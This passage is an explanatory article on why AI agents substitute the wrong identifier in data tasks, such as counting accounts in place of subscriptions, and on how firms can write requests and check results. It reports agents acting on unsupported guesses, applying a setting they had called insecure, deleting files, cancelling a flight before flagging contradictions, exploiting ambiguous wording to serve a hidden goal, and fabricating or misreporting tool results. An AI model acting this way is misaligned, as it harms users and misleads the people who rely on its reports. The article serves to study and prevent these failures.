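The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. In the study by Mahmud and Kandogan, the agent ranked the most demanding job titles by counting rows, which works with any table, whereas comparing the qualifications for each job would have taken more work. It also ranked intersections by total deaths, which it could get by adding up one column. The agent seems to have chosen the most readily available measure in both cases, but the researchers didn't test whether rearranging the data would change its choice.

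*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut by agents that operate a desktop computer. A user says the current folder should contain a script that tidies up files and asks the agent to run it, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading either, and all the files were gone afterwards.

If agents do favour what is at hand, they should also make errors in the other direction when the finer label is easier to reach. The queries about negative balances fit this prediction. Each row held one balance, and the agent tested rows when it should have tested accounts over time. What one row of an agent's table represents may therefore help predict its mistake. An agent is likely to count accounts if its table lists accounts, and events if it lists cancellation events.

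### Context from earlier steps

An agent working on a long task gets many of its identifiers from its own earlier steps, a summary of them, or another agent. Suppose the firm first asks how many customers it has, and the agent counts accounts and answers "800". The firm only wanted a rough idea, so it doesn't object. When the firm then asks what share of customers cancelled, the agent follows its earlier answer and divides by 800, even though nobody decided that accounts were the right thing to count.

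Xu and colleagues examined how readily an agent accepts the information it is given. They read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in one, it stated the problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common first error, in 13 of the runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the result.

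This fits the *RITE* experiment, in which models noticed a planted category at the wrong level in only about 10% of runs. But the 30 runs all come from one model and include every kind of alteration, not just changes to earlier context. They are also all failures, so they exclude any run in which the model noticed a wrong value and recovered. The 27 silent failures therefore don't show how often the model misses a wrong value in general.

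A wrong tool description can do more harm than a more obvious fault. Xu and colleagues tested several ways of interfering with the tools of another model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered the model's success rate by about 5 percentage points, while rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21. They suggest that a false description does more damage because the tool still works and gives no error, so nothing prompts the agent to look again. The comparison is rough, because each group had only about 20 cases and the tasks differed.

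The same could easily happen with a data dictionary, the document that explains what each column means. If the firm's dictionary describes the account number as "unique customer identifier", an agent that follows it will count accounts instead of customers every time. The firm needs to correct the dictionary, since the agent followed it as written.

### The tendency to finish

An agent may also have noticed that the request was ambiguous but answered anyway to complete the task. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage this.

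Shayegani and colleagues call a broader version of this tendency "blind goal-directedness". They built 90 tasks for agents that use a computer, and 30 of these were ambiguous or lacked an important detail. In those 30 tasks, an agent might invent an email address, guess an amount to transfer, or overlook who can view a file. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models set out to act on an unsupported assumption in 74% of the ambiguous tasks and fully carried out the unwanted action in 43%.

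These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour. Another language model judged the runs, although it agreed with human judges on about 94% of a sample. The tested models are also old now.

The same researchers tried two additions to the agents' instructions. The first told the agent to consider safety, feasibility and context rather than pursue the goal blindly. The second also told it to pause and reflect before every step. Both helped most models. Across all 90 tasks, the second reduced blind goal-directedness from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. Since a few extra sentences made such a difference, the models must have been able to notice many of the problems.

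Noticing a problem doesn't always change what an agent does. One user asked an agent to protect confidential files with a setting that lets everybody on the computer read and change them. The agent wrote that this was insecure and that restricting access to the owner would be safer, but then applied the insecure setting anyway. Similarly, an agent could write that "customers" might mean accounts or subscriptions, then count accounts without mentioning the ambiguity in its answer.

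In more recent experiments, Lin and colleagues took 43 tasks that each called for one action and removed a record that the agent needed to justify it. Without the record, three combinations of model and harness acted much less often, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In nearly all of the runs where the agent acted, it had queried the tool that should have returned the record.

The researchers then varied how they presented the same 43 tasks:

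| What the agent was told | DeepSeek-V4 acted | GLM-5.2 acted | Qwen3.8 acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| The task is urgent | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| Missing evidence doesn't mean the action is safe | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| The requester has already checked the missing record, and it is fine | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

The agents acted far less often when the requester gave an assurance, though they should have acted more often if they were simply looking for a reason to finish. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the missing record, or it may have looked suspicious because the tool couldn't find one. Telling them the task was urgent didn't make them act more often either. The general warning didn't clearly help, which suggests that pointing to the specific gap matters more than asking for caution.

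Agents also stopped early in tasks where the right outcome was to investigate and then take no action. Depending on the model and harness, they took no action but left the investigation incomplete in 22% to 63% of runs. So some of what looks like eagerness to act may be a tendency to stop investigating too soon. In the March case, either tendency would lead the agent to return a percentage without opening the contract.

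### A reading that suits another goal

Sometimes an agent has a second goal that one reading of the request serves better. Suppose the system prompt tells the firm's agent to present the company in a good light. In the earlier example, the agent can lower the cancellation rate from 13% to 8.75% by counting only accounts that cancelled everything, and it can defend this as a reasonable reading of "customers who cancelled".

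Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin tested for this in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025). They gave models a goal, followed by an ambiguous instruction from a user who wanted something else. The stronger models could find a reading that served their goal. Those that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict between the two goals.

Unlike with the other causes, the agent here knows that there is another reading, so more information about what the words can mean won't necessarily help. Its errors will also keep favouring its second goal, whereas an agent that counts accounts out of habit will sometimes make the firm look better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows that models can serve a second goal in this way when somebody sets up a conflict, but not that they often do so in ordinary work, where the goals may not conflict at all.

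### Attribute substitution in people

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick describe a similar error in people, which they call attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one property of a thing instead judges another that comes to mind more easily, often without noticing. Kahneman and Frederick expect this when the required property is hard to assess, a related one comes to mind readily, and the person doesn't stop to correct the answer.

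One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently, many students who had just thought about their love lives used them to judge their happiness.

The intersection ranking closely resembles this, in that the agent had to compare fatality rates but compared the numbers of deaths at the same intersections. Counting accounts is a looser match, because the agent changes what it counts rather than which property it measures.

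The two tasks are also hard for different reasons. The students knew what the question was, but happiness is difficult to assess. The agent could have counted subscriptions just as easily, but it didn't know which count the firm needed. A person who answers an easier question can often correct this by thinking harder. The agent can't work out what a contract in somebody else's inbox says that way, though thinking harder may lead it to ask.

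Agents also vary in whether they notice the switch. The 27 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash expressed no doubt look much like people's unnoticed substitutions, but the agent that called a setting insecure and then applied it had clearly noticed. An agent that writes nothing about a problem may still have detected it, because its written reasoning may leave things out.

The comparison with people works better when somebody asks an agent to check an action. Lin and colleagues gave three combinations of model and harness all the evidence for 100 tasks, along with a correct action to assess for each. The agents approved the correct action in 95 to 99 of the tasks, and they rejected all 24 other actions that contained a wrong value. When they had to do the same 100 tasks themselves, they succeeded in only 28 to 52. Like people, they seem to be better at judging an answer they are given than at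 producing one. But when they did the tasks themselves they also had to find the evidence, so a failure to check their own work can explain only part of the gap.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can act together. In the March case, the missing contract makes the error possible, the word "customers" may make the agent more likely to choose accounts, and a tendency to finish tasks may keep it from asking. The firm can find out which causes matter for its agent by repeating the request and changing one thing at a time.

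The firm should use data in which each way of counting gives a different percentage. With the 1,000 subscriptions from the earlier example, an answer of 13% shows that the agent counted subscriptions, while 8.75%, 11.25% or 16.25% shows that it used accounts. The firm can then classify the answers without relying on the agent's explanation.

The firm also needs to run each version many times, because the same agent can respond differently to the same request. If the agent uses accounts in 16 of 20 runs, the measured rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 13 points. A drop from 80% to 70% after a change could therefore easily be chance, but a drop to 20% almost certainly isn't. Testing more than one request would also help, since the result might depend on the wording.

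Explicitly telling the agent to count subscriptions would be a poor test, because it would probably fix the error whatever its cause. The changes below are more specific, and each starts from the original request and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Possible cause | The one change to make | What should follow if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | Add the contract to the documents the agent reads | The agent counts subscriptions in most runs |
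| The account number is easier to reach | Swap the positions of the account and subscription columns | The agent counts subscriptions more often, even without the contract |
| "Customers" usually means accounts | Ask for "the cancellation rate" without using the word "customers" | The agent counts accounts less often, or asks what to count |
| The agent relies on earlier steps | Start a new session with the same request and data | The agent stops following its earlier count of accounts |
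| The agent tends to finish the task | Say that a question counts as a complete response | The agent asks what to count instead of returning a percentage |
| Another goal favours one reading | Reverse that goal, so that a high cancellation rate suits it better than a low one | The agent's answers move from 8.75% towards 16.25% |

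## Writing the task so that the agent asks or states its choice

The easiest way to stop an agent from counting accounts is to tell it to count subscriptions. This works only if the person writing the task knows there is a choice to make, and in the March case nobody knew. When the writer has overlooked the choice or can't settle it in advance, the firm has to rely on the agent's tools, its documents, or its willingness to ask. These take more work to set up, and several of them prevent other errors but not the use of a coarser identifier.

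### Naming the identifier in the request

In its weak form, the firm's request is one line:

> What share of our customers cancelled in March?

A strong form takes a short paragraph:

> Of the subscriptions that were live on March 1, what share had ended by March 31? Count each subscription number once, even if several belong to the same account. We'll use the figure to decide whether the price cut in our contract applies. Give me the two numbers you divided as well as the percentage. If the data doesn't show which subscriptions ended, tell me instead of using the account's status.

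The opening question defines the numerator and denominator. A subscription that began on March 10 and ended on March 20 is in neither, and one that a customer cancelled and then resumed before the end of the month doesn't count as ended. The next sentence names the identifier and defines what each unit of the count represents. "Subscriptions" alone might be enough, but some firms use that word for the whole account.

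Stating the purpose helps with anything the writer forgot, because an agent that can open the contract can look for the answer there. Asking for both numbers makes a substitution easier to see, because someone who knows the firm has 1,000 subscriptions will notice a percentage calculated from 800. The last sentence gives the agent instructions for when the required identifier is missing, which is when a substitute is most tempting.

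The drawback is that the writer has to think through what the decision requires, and somebody who asks an agent thirty questions a day won't do that for each one. The effort is worthwhile for figures that go into contracts and for actions that are hard to undo. For questions that come up every month, the firm can write the definition once and keep it where the agent always sees it.

### Restricting tools to valid values

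Many tools accept any text as an identifier. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) measured how often an agent using such tools makes up identifiers. Chethan simulated plants in six industries and gave an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B twelve analysis tools for each plant. The agent got 72 questions, one for each tool at each plant, in the words a quality engineer might use. If a question mentioned "the bonding station", for example, the agent had to work out that the station's identifier in the plant's records was S4.

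With free text, the agent invented the identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43%), using plausible names such as "BOND-1" and "TABLET-PRESS-1" that weren't in the database. According to Chethan, 27 of these calls returned no rows, which the agent took to mean that there was no data or no problem, and the other four caused database errors. An invented identifier can therefore be harder to spot than a failed lookup, because the query may return an empty result instead of an error. While developing the tools, Chethan saw the agent look up defects at "BOND-1", find none, and report that the bonding station's quality was excellent, when that station had the highest defect rate on its line that week.

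The paper's figures don't quite add up. The text includes the 27 empty results in the 31 inventions, but the results table lists them separately. Both give only 14 correct calls out of 72, so the text leaves 27 calls unexplained.

Chethan then limited each parameter to a list of the plant's real identifiers and explained what each one meant. The agent invented nothing, and all 72 calls gave correct results. The software accepted only values on the list, so it left the agent almost no way to invent one. The agent's choice of the right value each time is more informative. But no plant had more than 14 stations, none of the questions was deliberately ambiguous, and Chethan tested only one model. The experiment also introduced the list and the explanations together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, although Chethan expects that the list alone would have prevented most of the inventions.

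An agent given a list of valid values can still choose one that is too coarse. Suppose the firm's reporting tool has a "count by" setting that accepts "account", "subscription" or "invoice". The agent can't invent a fourth unit, but it can count by account when it answers the March request.

For actions, the firm can remove the coarser option. If the tool that ends subscriptions accepts only subscription numbers, an agent that starts from account 17 has to look up the account's three subscriptions and list the ones to end. It could still list all three, but only after seeing that there are three. Closing a whole account would then need a separate tool with a different name.

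This is less practical for reports, because people have good reasons to want either count. The firm can at least leave "count by" without a default value, so that the agent has to choose one and the log records the choice.

### Defining business terms

A semantic layer describes what a firm's data means: how to calculate each measure, which table to use for which question, and how to read terms with several meanings. It can be a document that the model reads or a program that builds the queries itself.

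Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the document form on a public set of retail data with 25 tables. They gave three models the same questions twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters written by an analyst. Each model had one attempt per question, without tools or feedback. The researchers dropped one of the 100 questions because its reference query needed too much memory. The results for the other 99 were:

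| Model | Correct with the schema only | Correct with the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Some of the errors it prevented were about what a row or a word stands for. For example, the inventory table has a row for each product, store and day, and models given only the schema often added up the stock across all days, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. They also used the wrong table for "sales", because one table covers online sales and another covers all channels. The document defined "sales" on its own as online sales.

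With the document, the models still got almost a third of the questions wrong. Many of these asked for statistics that the document didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations. Others needed long queries in which a small slip changed the result, and a few were worded ambiguously. Each model also missed between four and eight questions that it had answered correctly without the document, though this could partly be chance because it tried each question only once.

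Some caution is needed because both researchers work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software. The analyst who wrote the document knew the data, but not the final wording of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that someone who had seen neither the data nor the questions might have written a less useful document. Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, also judged the answers, but it did so under both conditions.

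For the firm, the relevant entry could be short:

> Customer: in contract reports, one subscription. In mailings, one account. Anywhere else, ask.

The entry has to define the term separately for each use, because a single definition would be wrong for either the contract reports or the mailings. People also have to agree on the definitions first, and Chethan notes that two business units may define the same term differently. Chethan estimates that writing the definitions for one plant takes four to eight hours once the information is available, plus one to three days to research an industry.

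The agent also has to read the document. Rumiantsau and Fokeev put their document directly in the prompt. They briefly mention an internal experiment in which an agent had to use tools to find equivalent knowledge. That agent did no better than the models that had only the schema. This fits the earlier finding on KramaBench that most of the benefit of a data guide came only when the system made the agent use it.

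In the other form of semantic layer, a program applies the definitions, so the model doesn't have to follow them. The agent asks for a named measure, and the program builds the query or returns an error if the measure doesn't exist. Rumiantsau and Fokeev didn't test this form, but they cite a benchmark by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which failures with this form were typically refusals, while models that wrote their own queries gave confident wrong numbers. If the firm defines both an account cancellation rate and a subscription cancellation rate, the agent can still ask for the wrong one, but the measure's name shows what the query counted.

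### Resolving the identifier before the agent acts

In Chethan's design, ordinary code looks up each submitted identifier before the tool call takes effect. If the agent submits "BOND-1", the code rejects the call and returns the valid options, S1 to S6, and the agent tries again with S4. The agent can't bypass the check because it runs outside the model.

The firm can also have this check count how many things an identifier refers to. If an agent tries to restart a machine by host name and two machines share that name, the code stops the call and returns both serial numbers. If the agent tries to end a subscription but gives account 17, the code returns subscriptions 501, 502 and 503. For a batch, the code can compare the number of things the agent would affect with the number it should affect. In the earlier example of closing accounts, those numbers were 250 and 130.

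This kind of check is easy to run and predictable, but it can only detect that there is a choice, not whether the customer wanted to end one subscription or all three. It also helps little with reports, where a count of accounts is supposed to cover many things at once.

A language model can make a broader check but is less predictable. She and colleagues built a system called ProvenanceGuard around the three tests described earlier, the last of which checks whether the context supports some other action equally well. For that test, the system hides the agent's proposed action from the checking model so that the model won't simply justify it. If the model finds more than one supported action, the system blocks the call.

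They compared this with asking a model directly whether an action was misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the user intended. Averaged over eleven models, the results were:

| Agent runs | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned runs, mostly with underspecified requests | Missed 44.3% | Missed 2.1% |
| 62 misaligned runs with a broader mix of errors | Missed 32.4% | Missed 18.7% |
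| 34 runs with nothing wrong | Blocked 10.9% | Blocked 14.5% |
| 326 runs that fully or partly completed the task | Blocked 31.2% | Blocked 13.0% |

So the system caught far more unjustified guesses and interrupted fewer of the runs that were making progress. With only 34 runs in the third row, that difference could easily be chance. The check cost about one cent per run on average with the four commercial models for which its cost was measured.

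Yet ProvenanceGuard would miss the March error for two reasons. It skips tools that only read data, on the grounds that they carry less risk, so it would not examine a query that counts accounts. It also judges each action against the agent's own plan. If the plan is to close the accounts of customers who cancelled, closing accounts may be the only action that fits, even though the request was to close whatever they had cancelled. She et al. acknowledge this second limitation. The firm could address the first by also checking any query whose result goes into a contract.

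### Deciding whether to ask

An agent that asks about everything is hardly better than doing the work yourself, so the firm needs a rule for when a question is worthwhile. The agent should ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the question, including the delay.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that counting accounts is wrong for the contract. A wrong figure would cost the firm $2,000, and answering a question takes $20 of somebody's time. Guessing costs 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 on average, so the agent should ask. With these costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1%.

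Now suppose a manager wants the same figure out of curiosity, and a wrong guess would only mean rerunning the query for $10. Guessing costs $3 on average, less than the $20 it costs to ask. The agent should answer using the more likely reading and say what it counted.

The rule assumes the answer will be right. If the person answering picks the wrong count 10% of the time, asking lowers the chance of an error from 30% to 10% and saves $400 instead of $600, which is still far more than $20. But a requester who doesn't know there is a difference may just reply "customers, obviously". The agent can make a useful answer more likely by showing how the answer changes the result: "By subscription the rate is 13%. By account it is 8.75% or 16.25%, depending on how I treat partial cancellations. Which does the contract use?"

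Working out the alternatives first can also make the question unnecessary. Running the query several ways takes almost no effort, and if every version leads to the same decision, the agent has nothing to ask. It is often easier to look something up than to ask, so an agent that can open the contract should do that before it interrupts anybody.

The number of questions also matters. A $20 question that comes up 500 times a year costs $10,000, and adding a line to the semantic layer to answer it would cost much less. People who get too many questions may also stop reading them carefully, which makes their answers less reliable.

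The weakest part of the calculation is p, because an agent that hasn't noticed the second reading will set it to zero. The formula can't correct this, but the firm can tell the agent which choices to look out for. A general warning did little in the experiments by Lin and colleagues described earlier, so "if the documents don't show whether to count accounts or subscriptions, ask before running the query" will probably work better than "be careful with ambiguous requests". Such an instruction is most useful when the right answer differs from contract to contract. If the answer is always the same, the firm should just state it.

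### How well agents judge when to ask

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents go ahead and hold back when they should. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or contradictory records, that means the agent must refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half the tasks right but no complete pair.

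On average, the 17 models correctly went ahead in 80.6% of the clear tasks but correctly held back in only 59.1% of the others. No model got both tasks right in more than 59.5% of pairs. The average was about 51% for tasks with a missing detail and 39% for tasks with an ambiguous action, the category closest to the March request. GLM-5 did best on ambiguous actions, at 53%.

It is harder to tell from these figures how often agents asked needless questions. Agents failed about a fifth of the clear tasks, but those failures include runs in which they tried to do the task and couldn't, as well as needless questions and refusals.

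Of the two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in more of the clear tasks, 90.5% compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 held back correctly in more of the others, 79.0% compared with 65.4%. By the rule above, a firm might prefer an agent like Opus 4.7 when errors are expensive and one like Gemini 3.1 Pro when they are easy to correct.

In the benchmark, the models showed no sign of being more careful when an action had consequences. They refused or asked in 63% of the unsuitable tasks that would have changed something and in 62% of those that only called for information. The firm therefore shouldn't count on an agent to weigh the loss in the formula on its own. It can state the loss in the request or require the agent to ask before certain actions.

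When agents should have held back, in 19.7% of runs they carried on as if nothing was wrong. In 17.8%, they took no action but didn't explain why, so the user wouldn't have known what was missing. In 2.6%, they indicated that they had held back even though they had already acted or delivered what the user asked for. In one flight-booking task, seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An instruction to ask should therefore specify when, for example "before you change anything".

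Liu and colleagues gave a refusal the same credit as a question, and nobody answered the agents' questions. So the scores don't show whether an agent would have asked something useful or made good use of the answer. Most models attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points between them may not be stable.

### Proceeding with a stated assumption

An agent can also make its best guess and say what it assumed. This suits tasks where a wrong guess would do little harm, and it lets the agent continue when nobody is available to answer.

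The agent should state the unit next to the number, as in "8.75% of accounts (70 of 800)", or in the column heading if the result is a table, so that a reader can catch a wrong assumption. In the March case, somebody copies the percentage into a contract, and a note three paragraphs further down would not be copied with it. If the question has several plausible readings, the agent can give a figure for each, but a reader who gets four percentages for every question will soon start to pick one without thinking.

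The agent's account of what it did can be wrong, as it was in the runs where agents falsely indicated that they had held back. The firm can avoid relying on that account by having code write the label from the query itself. Chethan's design similarly attaches to every result the definitions the system used and their version, so anyone who uses the result later can check them.

Stating an assumption is a weaker substitute for asking when a wrong guess would cause a large loss. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong and a wrong guess would lose $2,000, for an expected cost of $600. If the agent states its assumption and readers notice a wrong count 80% of the time before they use the figure, the expected cost falls to $120, which is still more than the $20 cost of asking.

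When the task involves an action, the agent has to state its choice before acting. If it says that it is about to close 130 accounts holding 250 subscriptions, somebody can still stop it, but a report after the closures comes too late for customers who have lost 120 live subscriptions. Stating the choice first amounts to asking a question, so whoever writes the task should take into account the time spent waiting for an answer.

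### When the specification is incomplete

Even the strong request leaves open whether a paused subscription is live and whether a free trial counts as a subscription. The writer could add a sentence about each and still miss something else, so specifying tasks carefully might seem pointless.

People who design objectives for robots faced this problem before language-model agents existed. A robot tries to maximise its reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the formula the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, because the two may differ. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) summarises the underlying assumption that designers tend to choose a formula that leads to good behaviour in the situations they are designing for. In a new situation, the same formula may lead to behaviour they never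 wanted.

The robot can then reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(intended | stated) ∝ P(stated | intended) × P(intended).

An objective is more likely to be the one the designer intended if it was plausible to begin with and if someone with that objective would probably have written what the designer wrote.

The same reasoning applies to the March request. Suppose people at the firm want accounts and subscriptions equally often, and they write "customers" 70% of the time when they want accounts and 30% of the time when they want subscriptions. After reading "customers", the agent should put the chance that the requester wants accounts at 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 70%. Guessing accounts therefore has the 30% chance of being wrong used above.

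But suppose the requester is used to a time when every account held one subscription. Both counts gave the same figure then, so people had no reason to choose the word carefully and wrote "customers" equally often whichever count they meant. The agent now can't infer from the word which count the requester wants, and has a 50% chance of guessing wrong.

*Inverse Reward Design* combines this inference with cautious planning, in which the robot avoids outcomes whose value it is very unsure of. The firm's agent could do the same when it has to close whatever customers cancelled in March. The 70 customers with a single subscription have no others to lose, so the agent can close their accounts under either reading. For the 60 who cancelled one of three subscriptions, the readings give different results, so the agent should leave those accounts alone and ask.

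An incomplete specification can therefore work if the agent recognises where the possible readings differ. The method has a gap here too, because somebody has to supply the objectives that the robot considers. An agent that never thinks of counting subscriptions can't infer from the word "customers" that the firm might want that count. The sentence about the contract in the strong request may help, because it gives the agent somewhere to look for readings it hasn't thought of.

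## Checking finished work for a substituted identifier

Suppose the agent has finished the March task and returned 8.75%. The query ran, the result has the expected column and the number looks reasonable, so it passes the usual checks. A more careful reviewer might compare the denominator of 800 with the number of accounts on the firm's list, and it would match.

A test on accounts with one subscription each can't reveal the substitution. Of the firm's 700 such accounts, 70 cancelled, so the rate is 10% under either identifier. A random sample is better but can still miss it. One account in eight holds three subscriptions, so about 26% of random samples of ten accounts contain no such account. Test data made up by hand may well be worse, since the easiest account to invent has one subscription.

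Running the query on the full data isn't a reliable check either. Karayannidis points out that nobody can tell a figure is inflated unless they know roughly what it should be. A manager who expected about 9% would accept 8.75% as reassuring even if it were wrong.

Error-monitoring software also has nothing to detect when the wrong identifier is valid. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor that stops an agent after repeated tool errors. The monitor stopped 3.2% of runs in which the test software put a wrong but valid value into a tool call, and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the wrong value.

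A check therefore has to compare the identifier the agent used with the one the decision requires.

### Finding the identifier the agent used

The reviewer should start with the agent's code or the arguments of its tool calls. A query that contains `COUNT(DISTINCT account_no)` counts accounts. `COUNT(*)` counts rows, so the reviewer has to find out what a row of that table represents. For an action, the reviewer should check the log of calls that the system executed.

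The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for these records. Gurram found that agents sometimes reported results from tools they had never called. This happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and the method probably undercounts such cases. Much of this happened because the test software let an agent write a tool call and a final answer together, then ended the run without making the call.

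Agents also misreport calls they did make. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that returned nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the model always reported the failure under the study's standard instructions. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, the model presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it in 45.3% of cases. Neither study measured how often a summary names the wrong unit, but a count of accounts also comes back without an error, so the agent gets no signal that it should qualify its answer.

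Reading the code can still mislead the reviewer if somebody has already grouped the data. For example, if a saved table called "customers" has one row per account, running `COUNT(*)` on it counts accounts, even though the word "account" doesn't appear in the query. The reviewer has to trace the table back to where its rows were created.

Once the reviewer knows which identifier the agent used, they can write it next to the one the task requires, such as "one per account" next to "one per subscription". This comparison only works if the reviewer has the required identifier right. A reviewer who hasn't seen the contract may write "account" for both and miss the substitution.

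### Counting the labels

The next step is to count the distinct values of each identifier. The firm's data has 1,000 subscription numbers and 800 account numbers, so a denominator of 800 shows that the agent used account numbers instead of subscription numbers.

Counting the distinct pairs of subscription and account number is also useful. If there are 1,000 pairs, each subscription belongs to one account, so accounts are coarser. If there are 1,010, some subscriptions appear under more than one account, perhaps because customers transferred them, so the identifiers are misaligned.

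Equal counts don't prove that two identifiers are interchangeable. A firm could have 800 accounts and 800 billing addresses even though some accounts share an address and others have several.

This step can also miss a query that counts the right things but takes their status from the wrong level. Suppose the agent counts all 1,000 subscriptions but uses the accounts table to look up whether each one ended. If that table marks an account as cancelled once the customer has dropped any subscription, 250 subscriptions appear to have ended, or 25%. If it marks only accounts that dropped every subscription, 70 appear to have ended, or 7%. The denominator is right in both cases, so the reviewer has to check the numerator and the denominator separately.

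### Building a test that can fail

A useful test needs at least one account whose subscriptions had different outcomes. Five subscriptions are enough:

| Account | Subscription | Ended in March |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes |
| A | 2 | No |
| A | 3 | No |
| B | 4 | Yes |
| C | 5 | No |

Each way of counting now gives a different result:

| What the query calculates | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of subscriptions that ended | 2/5 = 40% |
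| Share of accounts that cancelled anything | 2/3 = 66.7% |
| Share of accounts that cancelled everything | 1/3 = 33.3% |
| Average share cancelled per account | 4/9 = 44.4% |
| Share of subscriptions in accounts that cancelled anything | 4/5 = 80% |
| Share of subscriptions in accounts that cancelled everything | 1/5 = 20% |

The firm should run the agent's saved query on this data rather than asking the agent the question again, because the agent may write a different query.

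The test only distinguishes between the interpretations that its author thought of. A query that counts cancellation events would also return 2/5 here, because no subscription was cancelled twice. Adding a subscription that a customer cancelled, resumed and cancelled again would expose that mistake.

The same data can be used to check actions. If the agent's job is to close whatever customers cancelled, the firm can run the agent on a copy of the system and list what changed. An agent that closes account A also ends subscriptions 2 and 3.

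### Recomputing and reconciling

The reviewer can then recompute the figure from the subscription records, which gives 130/1,000 = 13% instead of 8.75%. It's best to also compare the numerators and denominators, because the rates can match by coincidence, as in the earlier month when both were 10%.

Whoever does the recomputation should write their own query without looking at the agent's, or they may repeat its choice of identifier. Even then, two people who rely on the same faulty data dictionary can make the same mistake. If the firm kept only a table of accounts, nobody can recompute the result by subscription.

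The last step is to check the result against a total from a system that the query didn't use. Suppose the billing system, which charges for each subscription separately, charged for 1,000 subscriptions in March and 870 of the same ones in April. Then 130 ended, which matches the recomputed figure.

But the other system also has to record data at the required level. If billing sends one invoice per account, it sent 800 invoices in March and 730 to those same accounts in April. The 70 missing invoices match the agent's 70/800, so the reconciliation appears to confirm the wrong answer.

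A total can also match even if the wrong subscriptions went into it. According to Karayannidis, when a total doesn't match, the reviewer learns only that something is wrong, perhaps months later and many queries after the one that caused the error.

### CalcG

Karayannidis designed an algorithm, CalcG, that automates the comparison of grains for a whole chain of queries. It uses the schema and the list of operations but does not read the data. Someone first declares the grain of each source table and of the intended result. CalcG then applies a rule to work out the grain after each operation in turn, and compares the final grain with the one declared for the result.

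For example, suppose the firm has a table of subscriptions and a table of accounts, each with one row per item. It wants a result with one row per subscription, from which it will calculate the percentage. The agent writes three operations:

| Operation | Rule | Grain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep subscriptions that were live on March 1 | Filtering rows doesn't change the grain | Subscription number |
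| Join the accounts table on account number | Take the first table's grain and add the second table's, leaving out the join column | Subscription number |
| Group by account number | The grouping column becomes the grain | Account number |

The join adds nothing to the grain because the account number alone identifies a row of the accounts table, and it is also the join column. CalcG has to choose the table order that gives the smaller set of columns, so here it must treat the subscriptions table as the first table. The reverse order would give the account and subscription numbers together, which identify every row but include a column that isn't needed.

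The final grain, account number, is coarser than the declared one, so the pipeline fails the check. As defined, CalcG only returns whether the two grains match. Karayannidis notes that, with no extra computation, it could also report how they differ and where the grain first differed from the intended one, here at the grouping.

Comparing only the final grain can miss errors. The inflated sales report described earlier ends with the intended grain, but the fault shows at the join, where the grain becomes finer than that of either table. The grain after each join should therefore be compared with the grain of the tables being joined.

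The March figure has a similar problem. The agent's final output is a single percentage, and every query that reduces a table to one row has the same final grain, whatever it counted. The firm therefore has to declare the grain of the table as it stands just before the division.

CalcG also depends on correct declarations. If the firm declares that the result should have one row per account, the pipeline above passes. If somebody declares that a source table has one row per subscription when it has one row per subscription per month, the grains calculated from it will be wrong. Karayannidis recommends checking the declared grain of each source against its data once, before relying on it.

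Even with correct declarations, CalcG can miss errors that don't affect the grain. It can flag chains of joins that might silently drop unmatched rows, but it can't show whether they did. It would also pass the query that counts subscriptions but uses each account's status, because that query keeps one row per subscription throughout, even though it returns 7% or 25%. The grain also doesn't determine whether a paused subscription counts as live, which is a business rule.

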